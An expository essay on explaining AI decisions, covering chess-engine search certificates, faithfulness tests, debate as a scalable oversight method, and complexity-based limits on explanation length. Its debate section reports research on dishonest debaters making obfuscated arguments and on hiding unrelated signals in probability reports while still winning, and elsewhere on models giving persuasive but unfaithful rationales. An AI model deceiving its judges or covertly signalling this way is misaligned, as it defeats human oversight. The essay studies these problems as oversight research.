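# Can a machine's reasons for a choice be given in a short explanation?

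## What an explanation of a machine's choice can mean

A chess engine is a program that analyzes chess positions and recommends moves. Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest, gives a move and a score, such as +0.45, for a position. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, 0.00 means that both sides have equal chances and a draw is nearly certain, and +1.00 means that White has a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. Before Stockfish 15.1 introduced this scale in 2022, +1 meant an advantage worth one pawn. A score of +0.45 therefore means that White stands somewhat better and would probably win fewer than half of such games, but it doesn't include a reason. Chess websites work out move labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant" from the engine's numbers.

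In a 2026 interview with the chess site Lichess, five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand said that people can still disagree with an engine, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) quote the remark at the start of *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, their attempt to put engine strategies into words. A player who distrusts a human coach's advice can dispute the coach's reasons, but an engine's score comes without any.

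The same difficulty arises wherever a program's output depends on more computation than a person can follow, and the research field that deals with it is called explainable AI. The problem was milder in the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Most modern programs have no such list and rely instead on a very large search, a very large amount of arithmetic, or both. The question is how much of that computation a short explanation can preserve.

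### How a search and a network arrive at a choice

An engine chooses by looking ahead. It starts from the current position and generates the legal moves, then the opponent's legal replies, then the answers to those. These positions form the search tree, with the current position as its root. A ply is one move by one player. The branching factor is the number of options at each step. It averages about 35 in chess, so a full search six plies deep (three moves for each side) would reach about 1.8 billion positions.

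The engine scores the position at the end of each branch, then works backward on the assumption that each side will pick the move that is best for it. This is called minimax. In a small example, White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to +3.00 and −1.00; after B, they lead to +0.60 and +0.45. Black would answer A with the reply that gives −1.00 and B with the reply that gives +0.45, so White does best with B, and the engine reports B with a score of +0.45. B followed by Black's better reply is the principal variation, or main line, which is the best play the search found for both sides. The number on the screen is the score of the position at the end of that line, which may never arise.

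Real chess engines skip most of the tree. They drop branches that look poor and search others, such as checks, more deeply. The Stockfish project reports that version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply at high depths. At that rate, a search 50 plies deep still covers some 640 million positions.

In Stockfish and many other programs, a neural network produces the scores at the ends of the branches. Its input is a list of numbers that encodes which piece stands where. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting values, called activations, feed the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every position, while the activations change with each one. The network gives no reasons in words,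 so a person who follows the search down to the decisive position finds another unexplained number there.

Researchers have two basic tools for looking inside a network. A probe is a simple model trained to read some fact from the network's activations, such as whether the white king is in check. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, though later layers may not use it. An intervention provides evidence about what the network uses. The researcher changes some activations and checks whether the output changes.

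### Four things that pass for an explanation

A chess puzzle that Cui and colleagues used shows how many different things could answer the question "why this move?". White's queen captures a knight on d5, and Black's queen recaptures. White's knight then jumps to c7, where it attacks the king and queen at once, and next move it takes the queen. This leaves White a knight ahead. Suppose an engine recommends taking the knight on d5 and a player asks why.

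One possible explanation is the program itself, meaning the source code and the weights. It is complete in the sense that anyone with a computer can run it and reproduce the choice. But the program is the same for every chess position, so it contains nothing specific to this knight on d5.

The trace, the full record of what the engine computed to reach this decision, does concern this position, but few people could use it. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that end users struggle to interpret a search from its raw statistics. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review that drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other, makes the stronger claim that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is "causal attribution", which is not yet an explanation.

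A justification explains why a choice is good, regardless of how the machine reached it. One sentence is enough to justify the queen capture: the sacrifice is temporary, because the knight fork on c7 wins the queen back. Cui and colleagues took roughly this justification from a 2003 puzzle book for children. The book's author had never seen Stockfish 16, the engine in their experiments, but needed only the position to justify the move. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that when programs write out their reasoning, the text may be a valid way to reach the answer without being how the program computed it.

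A causal explanation identifies what in the machine produced the choice. Suppose a crude program has a single rule, that the queen captures whenever it can. In this position it plays the same move as Stockfish. The fork justifies that move too, but the program never calculated the fork, so the causal explanation is the rule. One position later, the same rule may make the queen capture a defended pawn, a move with a causal explanation but no justification. With Stockfish, the fork is very probably part of the cause. If it is, the queen capture should lose its high score when the search is prevented from considering the knight's jump to c7.

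Philosophers make this distinction for human action too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A spokesman who cites obesity is right about the tax's effect but doesn't explain why the Chancellor introduced it.

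### Tests of an adequate explanation

One way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it helps anyone predict what the machine will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a measurement on this idea for language models, which are neural networks that produce text. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

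score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation scores 30%, because it added 6 of a possible 20 percentage points. Over 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ran from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative. But in 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, they led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

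An explanation that helps someone predict a machine's choice may still not identify the cause, however. Someone who has noticed that an engine nearly always castles early can predict castling without knowing what in the engine causes it. Many researchers therefore ask for faithfulness in a stricter sense. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as accuracy about the model's underlying reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, the power to convince a reader. Others use the word differently. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it improves prediction, and Cui and colleagues call a description of a chess strategy faithful if a player can recover the right moves from it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for explanations of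 a network's inner workings: they must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace how causes lead to effects, and be open to refutation. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), treats the last two as essential and counts simplicity among the main grounds for choosing between explanations that meet them, so brevity counts in an explanation's favour only if the explanation is first right about causes.

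Miller's review focuses instead on the person who asks. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. "Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Likewise, "it wins a knight" doesn't explain a choice between two captures that each win a knight. *Explainable Planning* (2017), which deals with programs that work out sequences of actions, rejects "because it got me closer to the goal" on similar grounds. It lists questions users do ask: why the program didn't do what they would have done, why its proposal is cheaper or safer, and why some action is impossible. In the tree above,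 the answer to "why B rather than A?" is the reply that gives −1.00, and the principal variation does not contain that reply.

An explanation can be shorter when it only has to say why one thing happened rather than another. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labeled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, it need only mention the six legs, not the eyes, wings or stinger. Miller also says that a good explanation is selective, because people expect one or two causes from a chain that may be endless. Most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the objection that older theories of explanation can handle contrasts, but still recommends contrastive explanations as practical, since explaining one event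 is easier than explaining a whole model. However, people often don't state the alternative they have in mind, and a program that guesses it wrongly will answer the wrong question.

Someone has to select the causes that an explanation gives. Miller notes that the explainer and the recipient may have different goals, and that a designer who wants users to trust a system could rank persuasion above passing on the true cause. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concludes that a fluent rationale should count only as a rationale, because its plausibility is no evidence that it identifies the source of a decision. The Chancellor's spokesman would easily pass Miller's tests with "It will reduce child obesity, and doing nothing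 won't", which is short, true and contrastive. Fixing the foil limits such explanations, but only if the person who asks gets to choose it.

The recipient must therefore be able to check the explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) includes this requirement in its definition: an explanation lets the recipient work out either that the planner's method does not yield the foil, or that it does and the foil is no better than the chosen plan. Anyone with a board can check the knight fork in seconds, although a full check would also have to cover Black's other replies. In the same survey's account, the questions and answers continue until the recipient is satisfied, which seems a poor place to stop if persuasive errors also satisfy people.

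A check also has to be independent of the thing it checks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method in which one component writes a text about a network's activations and another rebuilds the activations from that text. The reconstruction could succeed even if the text were wrong, because the two components could develop a private code in which ordinary words stand for something else. The paper proposes instead that the text be used to predict what the network will do when someone alters its activations, since the component that writes the text cannot control the result.

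Finally, the recipient has to be able to use the answer, which depends on who they are. For the queen capture, a language model given Stockfish's analysis wrote a description that had the correct moves but called the knight on d5 a pawn. A strong player will ignore the error and play the right move, but a beginner may wonder whether the description is of this position at all.

### One decision or all of them

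An explanation may be local, covering one decision, or global, covering everything the system does. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) classifies an explanation as global if it covers the assumptions behind a plan, the process that built it, or how the planner works in general. Either kind can be much longer than the other.

Suppose a program receives thirty yes-or-no facts and looks up its answer in a table that someone filled in by tossing coins. Any single answer can be fully explained in one line that lists the thirty facts and the matching entry. But the table has more than a billion entries that follow no pattern, so almost certainly no description of them all is much shorter than the table itself. A local explanation of this kind is true but gives no information about the next case. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures had the opposite fault, because it was worded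 as a general rule but failed in the neighboring case.

With minimax the lengths are reversed. The rule took a paragraph to state, and together with a way of scoring positions it determines every move a simple engine of this type will make. But the account of one move may run to millions of positions. To learn why the engine favored the capture on d5, even someone who knows the rule by heart has to carry out the search or trust a person or machine that has done so.

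## A chess move chosen by exhaustive look-ahead

A complete explanation of a chess engine's move need not include every position the engine visited, because much of the search goes into moves that turn out not to matter. For a simple engine, the number of positions that do matter can be calculated exactly, which shows how short a complete explanation can be. Few other cases allow such a precise measure.

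### From the full tree to a certificate

Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search stops there. The nine endpoints have these scores, from White's point of view:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| B | 4, 9, 8 | 4 |
| C | 3, 7, 9 | 3 |

Under minimax, each move is worth the lowest score in its row, so White plays A and the position is worth 5.

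A plain minimax program reads all nine scores, but it doesn't need them all. Suppose it starts with A and finds that White gets at least 5 there. It turns to B, where the first reply leads to 4. Black's other two replies can't make B worth more than 4, so the program drops B without reading the 9 and the 8. The first reply to C leads to 3, so the program drops C for the same reason. It has read five of the nine scores, and its answer is certain to match the minimax answer.

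Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score White is already sure of, which is 5 once the program has finished with A. Beta is the score Black is already sure of holding White to, and it allows similar cuts in deeper trees. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha-Beta*, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, proposed the idea in the mid-1950s, and several others found it independently. The wiki gives the example of a move that allows a reply winning a rook. If White has a better move, it doesn't matter whether another reply would win the queen.

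How many scores the program can skip depends on the order of its search. A program that begins with C, goes on to B and looks at the 9 and the 8 before the 4 will read all nine scores and still choose A. Hsu (2025), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, gives a similar example, in which one ordering of a tree lets the program skip four positions and another ordering of the same tree lets it skip none. But the order doesn't matter for an explanation, because someone can afterwards pick out the five scores that are enough to justify the choice. Those five are a certificate, since anyone who accepts them can check the choice without repeating the search. The certificate doesn't record how the program searched, and two programs that searched in different orders could produce the same one.

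The main line that an engine displays contains one of the five scores, the 5 at the end of A and Black's best reply. It omits the other two replies to A, without which nobody can tell that Black has nothing better, and it omits the refutations of B and C. (A later section covers experiments on whether people benefit from seeing such lines.)

### How long the certificate is

For larger trees, the smallest number of endpoints that can establish a value is

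b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where b is the branching factor, d is the depth in plies, and the brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. The formula usually carries the names of Knuth and Moore (1975), from *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, although the Chessprogramming wiki traces it to Michael Levin in 1961.

The formula has two large terms because proving a value means showing two things. Showing that White can get at least 5 takes a strategy tree for White, which names one move for White and covers every reply by Black. In the small example, this tree contains the scores 5, 6 and 7. Showing that White can't get more than 5 takes a strategy tree for Black, which has one answer to each of White's moves and contains the scores 5, 4 and 3. The main line belongs to both trees, so the formula subtracts one to avoid counting it twice, giving 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 scores.

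In chess, with 35 moves per position and a depth of six plies, the formula gives 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749 endpoints out of 1,838,265,625. This greatly reduces the engine's work, since it can ignore all but about one endpoint in 21,000, but it helps a human reader much less. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, without sleeping, would need about ten days to finish the certificate and nearly six centuries for the full tree.

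A forced win takes less work to prove, because no other move can be better and White's alternatives don't need to be checked. But if the win takes six plies to become clear, White's strategy tree still has to cover 35 replies at each of Black's three turns, or 42,875 lines.

The same counting shows what it would cost to answer narrower questions about a move, again at six plies with 35 moves per position:

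| What the explanation has to establish | Lines needed |
|---|---|
| The exact value of the position | 85,749 |
| That the chosen move is at least as good as every other | 84,525 |
| That it is at least as good as one named alternative | 44,100 |
| That the named alternative is no better than a value the listener already accepts for the chosen move | 1,225 |

Contrastive questions, which Miller recommends in his review as the ones people really ask, therefore only halve the work here. Most of the work is in showing that the chosen move is as good as its score, and this work is the same whichever alternative the listener has in mind. The work shrinks much more when the listener already accepts that score and only wants to know what is wrong with another move. In the small tree, a player who agrees that A is worth 5 needs a single score to see why B is worse.

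### Forcing moves, threats and shared positions

The formula assumes that every position has the same number of moves, that every line has the same length and that no position arises twice. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) point this out in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*. Real chess violates all three assumptions, which sometimes makes the certificate much shorter.

Checks have the most obvious effect, because a player in check often has only one or two legal replies. If Black has two legal replies at each of three turns, White's strategy tree shrinks from 42,875 lines to eight. If Black has only one each time, the main line is the whole proof. This is why the solution to a chess puzzle often fits on one line of print.

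A threat can shorten the proof nearly as much without restricting the legal moves. Suppose White threatens checkmate next move and 32 of Black's 35 replies do nothing about it. The sentence "otherwise White mates" covers all 32, and only the other three replies need their own lines. If this happens at each of Black's three turns, the full proof consists of 27 lines and 13 such sentences. A reader can check one of these sentences without playing through all 32 replies, by working out which pieces and squares the mate depends on and which replies interfere with them. A beginner who can't work this out has to try the replies one by one, and so needs a longer explanation than a master does.

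The queen capture from the children's puzzle book has a one-sentence justification for much the same reason. If Black doesn't take the queen, White stays a knight ahead, which covers nearly all of Black's replies. If Black takes it, the fork on c7 comes with check, so Black must answer the check and can't save its own queen.

A certificate can also be shortened because playing three moves in a different order often leads to the same position, which has to be treated only once. Using a tournament chess program, Plaat and colleagues found that merging these positions cut the smallest possible tree at nine plies to a quarter of its size. The certificate would still be very long, since the formula gives 54 million endpoints at that depth and a quarter of that is more than 13 million.

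There is also some freedom in choosing the refutations. An engine normally stops at the first reply that refutes a move, but another reply may refute it more simply. Plaat and colleagues describe a position in which one move starts a series of checks that wins a queen, while another leads through quiet play to a small advantage. Either is good enough for the search, but a person would much rather read the first. To find the shortest certificate, a program would have to compare such options throughout the tree. The options also interact, because a line that looks long on its own may be cheap if it runs into positions that another line has already covered. Plaat and colleagues concluded that the computation is infeasible at any depth of interest, so an engine may have found the best move, and a valid proof of it, long before anyone could find the shortest proof. (The minimax program itself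 fits on a page, but running it takes the whole search, and the next section deals with this trade-off between program length and running time.)

### Quiet moves

All these counts treat the scores at the endpoints as given. This is harmless when a line ends in checkmate, because anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm the result. The certificate for a forced mate is therefore a proof about chess, which a reader can check without knowing anything about the engine.

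A quiet move, such as placing a rook on an open file, by contrast, gives no check and may threaten nothing, so Black has some thirty replies, and no single sentence can deal with them all. The lines stop at the engine's search depth rather than at checkmate, while the game is still undecided. An evaluation function, which in Stockfish is a neural network, scores the position at the end of each line. Someone who read all 85,749 lines would have established that the move is best if the network's scores are right.

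That condition can matter a great deal. If the endpoint scored 5 in the small tree should have been 3.5, B is the best move, and the reader couldn't detect the mistake from the certificate. A coach would probably explain the rook move by saying that rooks belong on open files. This advice is useful and much easier to remember, but it generalizes about many positions and doesn't prove that the move is best in this one.

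### The proof that checkers is a draw

In checkers, researchers have done without the evaluation function. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and the computation had run almost continuously since 1989.

The team worked backward from the simplest endings to compute the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. They also searched forward from the start of the game until every line they needed reached a position in this database. Their checkers program, Chinook, used rough scores to decide where to search next, but the finished proof contains only wins, losses and draws.

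A proof of a draw needs two strategy trees, one with which Black never loses and one with which White never loses. Even so, the checkers proof covers only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings used in tournaments. For example, to show that one of Black's first moves (12-16, in checkers notation) doesn't win, the team needed only one adequate reply by White. One candidate would have left a single continuation to examine, but human analysts thought that it lost, and the program's preliminary analysis supported this, so the team chose another reply and solved the seven positions that could follow.

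For the 19 openings, the manager program sent 15.1 million positions to the search programs. Removing those unnecessary to the proof left 3.3 million. But each stored position required a further search of about ten million positions, which the team didn't save because the full tree would have filled many tens of terabytes. They estimate that the forward search covered around 10^14 positions, or one for every five million possible in the game.

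The proof completely explains why checkers is a draw, but no one could read it in a lifetime, and it contains no general principle that a player could use. If an opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show how to win, because proving a draw doesn't require that information. The team expected some skeptics, as there had been after the 1976 computer proof of the four-color theorem, so they checked their results extensively and had some of the computations independently verified. They also argue that a single wrong value forty plies from the start would almost certainly not change the result, presumably because a player who loses one route to a draw generally has another.

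### One line at a time

A person who doubts the result can test it by playing against the program instead of reading the proof. The doubter picks the moves for one side, and the program answers from the stored tree. When the line runs past the stored part, the program spends about two minutes recomputing the rest. The same method would work for the six-ply win in chess. The doubter would choose Black's three replies and see one line of six moves, while the other 42,874 lines would stay in the machine.

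How much this helps depends on how well the doubter chooses replies. If only one of the 42,875 lines fails, someone who picks replies at random has one chance in 42,875 of finding it in a single try. A strong player would be far more likely to find it, and a second engine more likely still. The person could then watch one machine defend the claim while the other attacks it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) developed this idea in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise machines more capable than they are. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In their example from the board game Go, a novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, the first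 copy for a reply, and so on to the end of the game, when counting the score shows who won. Irving et al. write that the reason the move is best is the whole tree of possible moves, but that one path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree.

They support this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. In one of their examples, a debater named Alice states how many primes there are below 2^40 (about a trillion), then states the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice splits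 that half again, and after forty rounds a single number is left, which the judge tests.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, one at a time. Given six pixels picked at random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit and could change its claim during the game. A single line of play is good evidence only if both sides have committed to a claim that the line can refute.

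A debate gives the judge something different from what the certificate would. A novice who watches one game of Go gets good reason to believe that the first move was strong, but learns why only along the one line the players chose. Even this indirect evidence depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Flaws that neither side can find

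When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people (*Debate update*, 2020), they found a serious problem with that assumption. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. In chess terms, Bob is sure the sacrifice is unsound but can't find the reply that refutes it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks a number X and makes two claims: that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X, and that it has none larger. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. They don't think this trick would fool a judge, who can see that factoring is hard. In their experiments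 with physics questions, however, they could build misleading arguments that looked just like honest ones. An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, and an honest debater may also be able to say only that a flaw is unlikely.

Barnes and Christiano argue that honest arguments, like dishonest ones, often don't reflect how the debater reached its view, so this mismatch can't reliably identify the dishonest ones. An expert may know an answer through intuition and long experience, and have to construct a separate step-by-step case for a layperson. Debate rewards a good justification regardless of how the debater came to its belief.

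One way around the problem is to have the debater write out every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, where the 2018 argument had allowed it an exponential amount. The opponent can then check the written steps directly instead of guessing which branch hides the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge has to read very little of such a record. Alice writes down every step of a computation, Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. If each step is a simple logical operation on two inputs, the judge reads log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits, which cover the step's location, its claimed result and the two inputs.

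In a debate about the six-ply chess tree, Alice would write down the values of all 1.9 billion positions. If the value at the root is wrong, somewhere a value doesn't follow from the values below it, or an endpoint has the wrong score. Bob needs only 31 bits to identify the place, and the judge compares one position with its 35 successors or looks up one score. The judge does very little work, but the record is no shorter, and the 2026 theorem places no limit on the debaters' abilities. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that a version of the argument that people can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, although the AI's own computation was short.

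*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the long record by moving the burden of proof. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob only estimates how probable each one is, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA example, Bob could call each of the two claims 50% likely, and Alice couldn't say which estimate to raise without knowing something about the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers.

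The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the probability of the main one. (An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.) The argument for a long forced win in chess seems unlikely to be stable. If each of its 42,875 lines has a 99.99% chance of being sound and the errors are independent, the chance that they all hold is about 1.4%. The argument would be more stable if White had several ways to win against each reply, since a mistake in one line needn't ruin it.

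None of this controls which true statements the judge hears. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for its own reasons. In the protocol they analyze, Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the judge tolerates small errors. She can therefore adjust each report slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the question. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while her chance of winning hardly changes. They propose having Bob look for deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this signaling but doesn't eliminate it. A chess engine with five winning replies to every defense has the same kind of freedom, and a player who sees one line at a time will form an idea of the position from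 whichever wins the engine happens to show.

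## Theorems on how short a complete explanation can be

The formula for a minimax certificate applies only to programs that search a tree. Two recent papers are about a minimum explanation length that would apply to any AI system. Both measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or computes a given function.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A million 7s in a row have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because the short program "print 7 a million times" produces them. A million digits rolled on a ten-sided die almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves.

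The same contrast exists between functions. The coin-toss table, which has an answer for each of the billion or so combinations of thirty yes-or-no facts, almost certainly has a complexity of about a billion bits. Another table of the same size might contain "yes" wherever an odd number of the facts are true. One line of code computes every entry, so its complexity is tiny. A neural network with a billion weights that had learned the odd-number rule would have the same complexity, because the measure depends on what a function does, not on how it was built.

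Most tables, like the coin-toss table, can't be shortened much. There are 2^n yes-or-no tables with n entries, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introduction to the field, mention later work that separates the structural information in an object from the random part. By that standard, the coin-toss table is entirely random, and despite its length it contains no structure for anyone to understand.

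The choice of programming language makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, because an interpreter for one language, written in another, has a fixed length. A more serious drawback is that no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone who finds a short program knows that the complexity is at most that program's length, but usually can't rule out a shorter program.

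### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, if

K(g) < K(f) − c

then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a constant that depends only on the programming language.

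To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then g and f would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would therefore be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The argument works even without the constant. The theorem is true almost by definition, because K(f) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces f completely.

The theorem requires only one wrong answer. An explanation of the coin-toss table that got a single entry out of a billion wrong would satisfy it, and most users would consider that explanation perfect. Rao also gives a lower limit for a simplified explanation's worst error, which is the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one. For a system that answers yes or no, this again means one wrong answer somewhere. If the system instead outputs a score on a continuous scale,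 an incorrect score can be arbitrarily close to the correct one, so the limit is zero. The limit also doesn't depend on how much simpler the explanation is than the system.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate L as the inputs change. One way to approximate such a function is to divide the input space into small cells and record one output for each. If L is 1, each input runs from 0 to 1 and the answer may be off by up to 0.1, then two inputs require 64 cells and ten require about a trillion. Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the calculation gives a length that is always sufficient, which may be far more than necessary. For example, the average of a thousand inputs is also smooth and has a one-line program. Rao adds that real data often occupy a small part of the input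 space, in which case far fewer cells are enough.

Local explanations, which only have to be accurate near one input, can be much shorter in Rao's framework. Suppose a program values a house at $300,000, and a change of one square meter in floor area moves the valuation by at most $3,000. Then "about $300,000" is accurate to within $3,000 for every house that differs from this one only by a square meter or less of floor area. Rao constructs this kind of explanation, which repeats the system's answer and adds that similar cases get similar answers. For larger neighborhoods, Rao uses a program that returns a suitable value for each small region, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. The result is therefore established only where the explanation is the answer itself.

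Rao derives a trilemma for regulators from the complexity gap. No regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators can limit the complexity of the systems they allow, set standards for how much error an explanation may contain, or accept that people won't be able to interpret some systems. Rao recommends rules that specify both a maximum complexity and a maximum error, and that are stricter where the risks are higher.

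Asking regulators to name an acceptable error seems sensible, but the theorem only weakly supports the trilemma. The proof assumes that the error becomes serious as systems grow more complex, but the lower limit it relies on doesn't grow. Rao's definition also treats an explanation as a stand-in for the whole system, so an explanation that always matched the system's output would count as perfect even if it worked quite differently inside.

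### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a complete account of its behavior has to include probabilities. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, cover such systems and also take into account how good the system is. They prove that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

In this formula, x is the input, y is the correct output, and Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives y. The first term is the prediction loss, which is 0 if the system is certain of the correct output and 10 bits if the system gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024. ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y|x) is the complexity of the correct output, measured as the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that is the same for every system and input. Apart from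 small terms, the prediction loss plus the length of a completely faithful explanation can't be less than the complexity of the correct output. The same holds on average over all the inputs the system receives.

An explanation is completely faithful, in Suzuki and Wang's sense, if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This excludes arbitrary labels, such as "system 4,817" in a numbered list of all AI systems, because no program could compute a system's behavior from its number unless the numbering itself encoded that behavior.

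The proof uses the explanation to compress the output y. Anyone who knows the system's probabilities can give shorter codes to more likely outputs, so that the code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation supplies the probabilities, and the code identifies y. Together they form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than C(y|x), the length of the shortest such program. The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

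Suppose the shortest program that produces the correct answer to some question is 1,000 bits long, and the system gives that answer a probability of 1 in 1,024. If we ignore the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 970 bits, or about 140 characters of plain English text.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold:

- The environment is complex, meaning that only long programs produce the correct outputs.
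- The system performs well, so its prediction loss is small.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang study shortness instead, which is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. They estimate that a person could read about 4 billion bits in a year without a break. Reading the weights of a small language model, with 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years. A long explanation can still be easy to follow if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, but Suzuki and Wang reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, and the inequality applies to that equivalent too.

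Suzuki and Wang think complete faithfulness is the condition to give up. Language and images are complex, nobody wants a system that performs badly, and an explanation nobody can read is useless. Explanations should therefore cover the parts of a system's behavior that matter for the application, and governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. They make one exception for cases where a simpler, less accurate system is acceptable, since that system can be explained completely.

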